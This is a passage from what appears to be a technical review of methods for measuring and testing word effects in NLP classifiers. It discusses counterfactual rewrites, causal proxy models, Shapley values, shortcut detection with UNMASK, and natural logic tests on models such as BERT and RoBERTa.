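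For BERT, the best earlier method had an error of 0.74, measured by Euclidean distance. On this measure, moving all the probability from one rating to another is a change of 1.41. Causal proxy models trained on 19,684 pairs with human rewrites reduced the error to 0.45. With borrowed reviews instead of rewritten ones, the special-token version had an error of 0.63, so the quality of the pairs matters a great deal. Adding human rewrites to the training data of an older method lowered its error only from 0.74 to 0.73, which suggests that the proxy models' improvement comes from what they learn to do and not just from the extra data.

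The proxies rate reviews about as accurately as the original classifiers, so Wu and colleagues suggest deploying a proxy in the classifier's place. When a classifier is already in use, a proxy only predicts its behavior. The proxy is trained and tested on the same kinds of edits to the same kind of review. Its low error shows that it can predict how better service affects a restaurant rating, but the test doesn't show how well it would predict the effect of an unfamiliar change.

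### Counterfactuals written by language models

A language model can also write the missing version of a text. Gat, Calderon and colleagues asked ChatGPT to change one aspect of a review and leave the others alone in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (2023). They ran the classifier on the result and used the change in output as the predicted effect. They also fine-tuned T5, a much smaller model, on human rewrites. As a faster alternative, they trained a network to find the most suitable existing review. The table gives the errors for a BERT classifier, measured by ordinary distance, using either one alternative text or the average of ten.

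| Source of the alternative text | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on human rewrites | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| ChatGPT with three examples | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| ChatGPT without examples | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Trained matching | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Random review with the right opinions | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Random review with the desired opinion of one aspect | 0.96 | 0.78 |

Generated texts did much better than existing ones, and averaging helped every method, probably because it evens out chance differences in wording. The classifiers and test conditions differ from those used for the causal proxy models, so the errors aren't directly comparable. The borrowed-review baseline, for example, has an error of 0.81 here.

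Gat and colleagues also propose a minimum standard called order-faithfulness. If a method ranks one change above another, the first must have a larger average effect. They prove that explanations based on counterfactual approximations always meet this standard, while a method that uses only observed data can fail it because of a hidden confounder. The proof relies on the approximations producing the same average prediction as true counterfactuals. Whether ChatGPT's rewrites do so must be tested, and the errors in the table show that they are imperfect for individual reviews.

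They then built a new dataset about the positions people take on topics such as abortion, for which GPT-4 wrote the alternative versions, and the test treated these as correct. This costs far less than hiring crowdworkers, and the results resembled those from the restaurant reviews. But it brings back the circularity that Pham and colleagues found. If language models rewrite texts in similar ways, such as by making complaints more polite, a method that uses ChatGPT's texts will predict the effect of GPT-4's texts too well. Comparing a sample of the generated versions with human ones would show how large this advantage is.

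### What a sound test of a word effect would need

The right test depends on what the method is claimed to estimate. If that quantity has an exact definition, such as a Shapley value under mask-token removal, the experimenter can compute it for short texts and compare it with the estimate. A ten-word review requires only 1,024 classifier outputs, one for each combination of masked words. Deletion curves are unnecessary here, and they can rank exact scores below others, as the example with "pleasant" shows.

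The claim that a classifier relied on a word needs to be tested against a measurement that doesn't use the method's own way of removing words. Human rewrites are a good source of such measurements. *CEBaB* includes edits that remove an opinion, so that "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor". The resulting change in the classifier's output can be compared with the effect of masking "but rude waiter". Several people should write each version, because the variation in the classifier's outputs across their texts shows how closely any method could match them. Human rewrites work for phrases, but people can rarely remove a single word such as "rude" without changing the words around it.

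To test estimates for single words, researchers can build a classifier that they know relies on a particular word. They could plant "artichoke" in random training reviews and make the label depend on it, much as Frees and Pollack did to test their estimator, then confirm the dependence by adding the word to new reviews. A method that gives "artichoke" a low score has failed. Researchers should also plant two interchangeable words and two that matter only in combination, because single-word scores are unreliable in those cases. A method that works on planted words may still fail on ordinary ones, whose effects are weaker and depend more on context.

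A test of estimated effects should compare methods on the same classifier and repeat the comparison with several training seeds. It should include, as baselines, random words and a random search that uses the same number of classifier runs as the method under test. The final scores should come from an operator that none of the methods used to choose their words.

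## What word effects show about how a classifier decides

After measuring the effects of thousands of words, an experimenter usually states a decision rule, which describes how the classifier will treat texts that nobody has tested. An example is "praise raises the score and words like 'the' don't matter". Even if the experimenter trusts every measured effect, the rule needs its own evidence because it also covers untested texts.

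### Sentiment words in three networks

Li and colleagues compared three classifiers trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of 11,855 film-review sentences with five labels from very negative to very positive. One was a plain recurrent network and two were LSTMs, which are recurrent networks with gates that control what information they keep. One LSTM processed each sentence from left to right, and the other processed it in both directions. They scored each word with the same formula they used for dimensions of word vectors, averaging over the test sentences that contain the word. A higher score means erasing the word did more harm.

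| Word | Two-way LSTM | One-way LSTM | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|
| wonderful | 9.52 | 3.29 | 0.70 |
| greatest | 9.46 | 5.59 | 0.74 |
| hated | 6.56 | 3.51 | 4.34 |
| disaster | 3.73 | 3.36 | 0.02 |
| love | 1.68 | 1.79 | 1.00 |

The scores show that the two-way LSTM's predictions depended more on most of these words than the plain network's did, at least on this scale. Li and colleagues suggest that this is because gates help an LSTM focus on words that carry sentiment, but the scores don't test that explanation. Both LSTMs have gates, so gates can't explain the gap between the two LSTMs. The networks also differed in accuracy, with 52.6% for the two-way LSTM, 50.1% for the one-way LSTM and 45.3% for the plain network.

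The formula gives extra weight to confident predictions, which could also produce part of the gap. A word scores 50 if removing it lowers the log-odds of the correct label from 6 to 2 in one network, but only 8.7 if removing it lowers them from 1 to −3 in another, although the log-odds fall by 4 in both.

*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) provides a fairer test of architecture because it holds more things constant. It trained LSTMs and Transformers, the family that includes BERT, on the same randomly labeled strings of zeros and ones, using networks with similar numbers of parameters and many training settings. The Transformers learned functions that were much less sensitive to changes in the input, so architecture can make a difference. But sensitivity also increased during training, including on two sentiment datasets, so the length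 of training could also explain a gap like the one Li and colleagues found.

### Words that count against the right answer

Li and colleagues looked for mistakes among the words with negative scores, whose removal made the correct label more probable. They found four patterns in the two-way LSTM's most negative scores:

- **Plot and description.** A favourable review says that a film "evokes shame" in those responsible for a conflict, and "shame" scores −0.84.
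- **Reversed meaning.** "Bonehead" scores −0.82 in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer".
- **Irony and unreal situations.** "Enjoying" scores −0.81 in "i should be enjoying this", and "best" scores −0.80 where a reviewer calls low expectations the best way to enjoy a film.
- **Concession.** "Revelatory" scores −0.90 in "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", which has a negative label.

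These lists are useful for finding sentences to investigate, but a negative score doesn't prove that the network made a mistake. A score of −0.90 could mean that removing the word raised the probability of the correct label from 0.05 to 0.74, which would correct an error, or from 0.80 to 0.98, when the network already favored the correct label. "Revelatory" is also real praise, so a careful human reader would find the sentence more negative without it, and a good classifier should give the word a negative score. The cases of irony are better evidence of a fault, because "best" isn't used as praise in its sentence.

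The scores also don't show how the network used "but". Testing whether it handles concession would require changing that part of the sentence, for example by comparing "flat, but with a revelatory performance" with "a revelatory performance, but flat". A network that handles concession should usually give more weight to whatever follows "but".

### General rules and averages

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022) tested in *ExSum* how well general rules about word effects hold. They estimated words' Shapley values for a RoBERTa classifier trained on the same treebank. In one sentence "memorable" scored 0.48 and "for" scored −0.02, which suggests that strongly positive words have large scores and function words have scores near zero. They then tested the more precise claim that every word more positive than "memorable" scores between 0.48 and 1, and found it true for 3.1% of such words. To make it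 true for 90%, they had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, at which point the rule means little more than that positive words rarely count against a positive label.

The claim about function words held more often but still failed for many of them, as only 64% scored between −0.05 and 0.05. The range needed to cover 90% of them was skewed toward positive scores. Zhou and colleagues attribute this skew to the classifier responding more negatively to ungrammatical sentences, such as those with a function word masked.

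They then spent about three hours writing nine rules that covered every word. On new sentences the rules were right for 89.4% of words, but their ranges were so wide that a randomly chosen score would have fallen inside them about 74% of the time. The exercise is valuable mainly because it measures how little they had learned from the scores, which they couldn't have done by reading ten explanations and forming an impression.

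A separate rule for each word doesn't solve the problem. In a second task, a BERT classifier decided whether two questions had the same meaning. Zhou and colleagues predicted each word's score from its average in the sentences they had studied. On new questions, these predictions were right for 84.4% of the words they covered, while eleven handwritten rules of about the same precision were right for 90.0% and covered every word. Under one of those rules, a word shared by both questions should score about the same in each. A word's average can't capture this, because the score depends on what the other question contains.

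Averages can also hide opposite effects, such as those of "not" in "not bad" and "not good", and they depend on the mix of texts. Suppose a classifier adds 1.5 to the log-odds when "cheap" describes a meal and subtracts 1.5 when it describes furniture. With equal numbers of both kinds of review, the average effect is zero. With 300 meal reviews and 100 furniture reviews, the average is 0.75, although the word doesn't have that effect in any review. Reporting the spread of the effects would reveal this variation, and grouping the reviews by the noun next to "cheap" would explain it.

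### Why a word can predict the label without moving the model

Some rules concern shortcuts, patterns that help predict the label in the training data but are not logically related to it. Counting how often a word occurs in each class can suggest possible shortcuts, but as the "soundtrack" example showed, a correlation doesn't prove that the classifier uses the word.

*Competency Problems* (2021) argues that no single word should carry information about the label in a task that requires understanding language, so every such correlation is spurious. It also shows that even a slight bias in how people collect the texts will produce statistically significant correlations once the dataset is large enough. For example, if a word appears in 51 positive reviews for every 49 negative ones, the imbalance is indistinguishable from chance after 1,000 reviews but lies two standard errors from an even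 split after 10,000. A significance test would then flag the word, although it would barely help a classifier predict the label.

In *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022), Eisenstein uses a toy grammar to show that the correct label, like a classifier's prediction, can correlate with a word it doesn't depend on, or depend on a word without correlating with it. Since nearly every word correlates with the label to some degree, he argues that people need to know the subject to decide which correlations are a real threat.

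A word may have little or no effect on a classifier's predictions even if it correlates strongly with a label in the training data. The word may be too rare to affect training much, or other words in the same texts may already supply the information. Pre-training can also influence which words a model relies on, so two models trained on the same labelled examples may rely on different words.

### UNMASK, a search for shortcuts

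In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) both search for correlations and test whether a particular classifier uses them. Their main task is MNLI, whose sentence pairs resemble those in SNLI. Each pair consists of a premise followed by a hypothesis, and is labeled entailment (the hypothesis follows from the premise), contradiction or neutral.

The language model GPT-4o first reads 5,000 examples in small batches, without their labels, and proposes patterns. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair, such as a check for "no", "not" or "never" in the hypothesis. This makes the pattern exact, and the same code can later confirm that an edit has removed it. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against examples. After faulty code is repaired and duplicates are removed, 172 of the 625 proposals remain.

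Ravuru and Srivastava then tested whether each pattern was associated with a label, corrected for the large number of tests, and required the result to hold in held-out examples. They kept the ten best patterns. They measured association with the odds ratio. For example, the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the hypothesis contains negation as when it doesn't.

To find out whether a classifier depends on a pattern, GPT-4o rewrites examples so that the pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The code checks the removal. Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without seeing the intended answer, and GPT-4o tries again if the label has changed. If $x_j$ is an original pair, $x'_j$ its rewritten version and $y$ the label associated with the pattern, the average shift over $n$ pairs is

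$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[p(y\mid x'_j) - p(y\mid x_j)\big].$$

A negative shift means that the original wording had raised the classifier's probability for $y$. A pattern counts as confirmed if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and the fall is statistically significant. The table gives the average shift for BERT over three training runs.

| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | Shift (points) | Confirmed for |
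|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two words in common | Entailment | 3.49 | −15.0 | Both models |
| Over half of the shorter text's words in common | Entailment | 3.18 | −13.2 | Both models |
| Over 40% of all distinct words in common | Entailment | 3.08 | −11.4 | Both models |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | −11.1 | Both models |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in only one text | Contradiction | 5.58 | −8.6 | Both models |
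| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | −7.9 | Both models |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both texts, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | −10.1 | BERT only |
| "There", "is" or similar in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | −6.8 | BERT only |
| "And" or "but" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | −6.7 | BERT only |
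| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | −7.4 | Neither |

The differences between BERT and RoBERTa are the best evidence here that a model doesn't necessarily learn to rely on a correlation in its training data. Both learned from the same examples, and Ravuru and Srivastava tested them on the same rewritten pairs. For the pattern with "there" and "no", the shift was significant in BERT (p = 0.0025) but not in RoBERTa (p = 0.91).

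The last row is weaker evidence, although it has the highest odds ratio and Ravuru and Srivastava use it to make the same point. With only 27 rewritten pairs, the test had about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. BERT's shift of −7.4 points is larger than two of the confirmed shifts. It equals 0.32 standard deviations, compared with 0.28 for negation in the hypothesis, which passed the test because it had 421 pairs. Nobody yet knows, then, whether BERT uses this pattern.

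Each shift is an upper limit on what a pattern contributes by itself, because when an example contains several patterns, GPT-4o tries to remove them together. In a test on toxic online comments, rewriting comments that contained interjections lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 points, but when GPT-4o removed only the interjections, the shift was no longer significant (p = 0.068).

Other errors can make the measured shift too small. In one example, the hypothesis is that neither Hindu nor Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form because "no one knows this construction style". The accepted rewrite uses "cannot" and "is unknown" instead, which removes the listed negation words but keeps the negation. If BERT responds to "cannot" much as it does to "neither", the measured shift understates BERT's reliance on negation.

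Ravuru and Srivastava also used the patterns to repair the classifiers, an aim they share with FIND, which lets people disable hidden features. They trained each classifier together with a small model that received only the patterns as input, so that learning the patterns would help the classifier less. They tested the classifiers on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading, as in "the judge saw the lawyer" and "the lawyer saw the judge". BERT's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 65.0%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell by no more than 1.2 points. RoBERTa's accuracy on HANS rose by 4.1 points from 74.5%.

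This supports the claim that shared words had misled BERT, but it doesn't confirm that each pattern was judged correctly. With a simpler version of the same training, the patterns from UNMASK raised BERT's accuracy by 11.4 points. A list of words chosen only by their correlation with the labels, without testing the classifier, raised it by 8.1 points in a single run.

### What rewriting measures and masking does not

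On sentiment, the search returned words strongly associated with the labels, such as "superb", "excellent" and "terrible". UNMASK could test five of these words on SST-2 and eight on IMDB, and it confirmed none of them for BERT. The average shifts were under one percentage point. Taken at face value, this contradicts experiments in which masking a word of praise lowers a positive score.

Masking and rewriting measure different effects. Suppose a classifier gives "A superb film" log-odds of 3, and masking "superb" lowers them to 0. A rewrite that must keep the review positive might be "A film of the highest quality", and the log-odds could still be 3. The effect of "superb" is then 3 by masking and 0 by rewriting, because masking removes the praise along with the word, while the rewrite only changes how the praise is expressed. The result for sentiment shows that BERT's output hardly depended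 on whether an opinion was expressed in these particular words or in others. Ravuru and Srivastava overstate this result when they describe the words as correlations that the model has learned to ignore.

Masking would be a poor test for shortcuts for the same reason. If the premise is "She plays every day" and the hypothesis is "She never plays", replacing "never" with a mask token may remove the contradiction, so even a perfect reader would change the answer. A drop in the probability of "contradiction" would not show whether the classifier had compared the two sentences or had relied only on "never". A rewrite that keeps the contradiction can distinguish the two.

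A rewrite changes more than the target. One reviewer checked 100 accepted rewrites from UNMASK and found that 94 kept the correct label, but a rewrite can keep the label and still alter the tone or length. *RATE* (2024) describes a way to detect such side effects in reward models, which score the answers of language models. A language model rewrites a text to change one property, then rewrites the result to change it back. If the rewriting affected only that property, the scores should return to where they started. Any remaining difference comes from side effects, and the method uses the second rewrite to correct for them. UNMASK has no such control, and adding one would show how much of a 7-point shift comes from the rewriting itself.

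### Edits that should change the answer and edits that should not

When the correct rule is known, researchers can check whether a classifier's responses fit it. Natural logic provides such a rule for some sentence pairs. Brown sugar is a kind of sugar, so "I have brown sugar" implies "I have sugar". Negation reverses the direction, so "I do not have any sugar" implies "I do not have any brown sugar". The correct answer depends only on which term is broader and whether the surrounding sentence reverses the direction.

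Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Transformer-Based NLI Models*, made about 84,000 edits. Some replace the two terms, and others replace the sentence around them. Each group has one set of edits that should change the answer and another that should not. For example, replacing "pc" and "machine" with "tree" and "fruit tree" in "There's a cat on the..." should change the answer, because not every tree is a fruit tree. Replacing "students" and "first-year students" with "people" and "women" in "There are no... yet" should not change it. The measured effect is the share of edits that change the predicted label.

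| Model | Label changed when it should | Label changed when it should not | Accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on SNLI | 35.0% | 34.1% | 62.0% |
| RoBERTa trained on MNLI | 61.3% | 34.3% | 94.1% |
| The same RoBERTa with further training on HELP | 75.4% | 27.6% | 66.8% |
| InfoBERT | 67.4% | 29.1% | 94.3% |

These results are for replacing the two terms. HELP is a dataset for teaching this kind of reasoning, and the accuracy figures merge "contradiction" and "neutral" into one label. BERT responded to 35% of the relevant edits and to irrelevant edits just as often, so testing only the relevant ones might have suggested, misleadingly, that it had learned part of the rule.

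Accuracy on MNLI did not predict these results well. The RoBERTa trained on HELP came closest to the rule, yet its accuracy was about what one would get by always answering "does not follow". Some of that drop may have a trivial cause, since models number their labels differently and a mismatch is possible, according to an earlier version of the study.

Replacing the surrounding sentence exposed a larger weakness. Models trained only on the large benchmarks usually kept their answer when it should have changed, and RoBERTa changed its answer slightly less often when it should have than when it shouldn't have. In the earlier version, *Estimating the Causal Effects of Natural Logic Features in Neural NLI Models* (2023), Rozanova, Valentino and Freitas suspect that such models simply answer "entailment" whenever the second term is broader than the first, regardless of the surrounding sentence.

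This can't be the whole rule. A classifier that followed it exactly would never change its answer when the relation between the terms stayed the same, but in their own results RoBERTa did so in 34.3% of cases. The particular words must also matter. The results for sentences may also be affected by how strange some of the edited texts are. One edit turns "You can't live without fruit" into "All fruit study English", and a classifier's answer to that may be poor evidence of how it handles sensible text.

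A word can shift a model toward the correct answer without shifting it enough to change its choice. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) compared prompts with and without negation and found that adding negation consistently shifted the models' preferences toward the correct answer, but their accuracy was still much lower on the negated prompts. For example, if negation lowers the log-odds of the wrong answer from 5 to 1, the effect is large and in the right direction, but the model still chooses the wrong answer.

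### Different rules with the same word effects

Even complete and exact word effects may be consistent with several decision rules. In an invented example, classifier A adds 2 to the log-odds for every word of praise. Classifier B does the same, except that it subtracts 2 if "not" comes directly before the word.

| Text | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| "great cast, funny script" | 4 | 4 |
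| "great" removed | 2 | 2 |
| "funny" removed | 2 | 2 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 |
| "not great" | 2 | −2 |

If a review doesn't contain "not", removing words can't add it, so the two classifiers agree on the full text and on every shortened version. Their leave-one-out scores, phrase effects and Shapley values are therefore identical for that review. To tell the classifiers apart, an experimenter would have to insert "not" or choose a review that already contains it, such as one with the phrase "not bad".

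*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a more general result for methods, such as Shapley values, whose scores add up to the model's full effect and combine in a simple way when models are added together. For any score, and any way a model might respond to small changes in a feature, some model has both that score and that response. Two models can therefore receive the same score for a feature even though one model's output rises with the feature and the other's falls. Someone who has only the scores can do no better than guess which model is which. The proof allows a very wide range of models, so it doesn't show how often this happens with trained classifiers.

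A better approach is to state a rule first and then test predictions that would fail if it were wrong. Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues (2026), in *Polarity Composition Hypothesis*, did this with two open language models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini. Each prompt gave some assumptions, such as "John did not visit PlaceA", and a claim, such as "John visited PlaceA", which the model had to judge true, false or unknown. Let $p_a$ and $p_c$ be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one, and let $m$ be 1 if the assumption and the claim describe the same event and 0 otherwise. The proposed rule is

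$$r = m \cdot p_a \cdot p_c,$$

where 1 means true, −1 false and 0 unknown. In the example, $r$ is 1 × (−1) × 1 = −1, so the claim is false. If the claim were about PlaceB, $m$ would be 0 and the negation shouldn't matter.

When the prompt contained three assumptions, adding or removing "did not" in the relevant one changed Qwen's preference between "true" and "false" by 14.3 in log-odds. The same edit to an irrelevant assumption changed it by 0.39. Doan and colleagues point out that even this contrast doesn't identify the mechanism, since different computations could produce the same answers.

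They therefore looked inside the models for parts of the hidden vector that behave like $m$ and like the product $p_a p_c$, and replaced those parts with values from other prompts. In prompts whose answer was "unknown", replacing both parts made Qwen give the answer predicted by the rule in 92% of cases when that answer was "false" and 98% when it was "true". Replacing either part alone did so in less than 3% of cases. This result supports the rule much more strongly than the word effects do, because it tests the intermediate steps as well as the answer.

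But the part that should carry $p_a p_c$ did not keep a fixed meaning. Doan and colleagues copied it from prompts without a matching event into prompts with one, choosing cases where the product was the same in both. The answer should have stayed the same, but in Qwen it did only 11% of the time. The models may compute the product only when the events match, or store it differently when the events don't match. Even when the events match, the experiment can't distinguish this part from one that just stores the answer "true" or "false".
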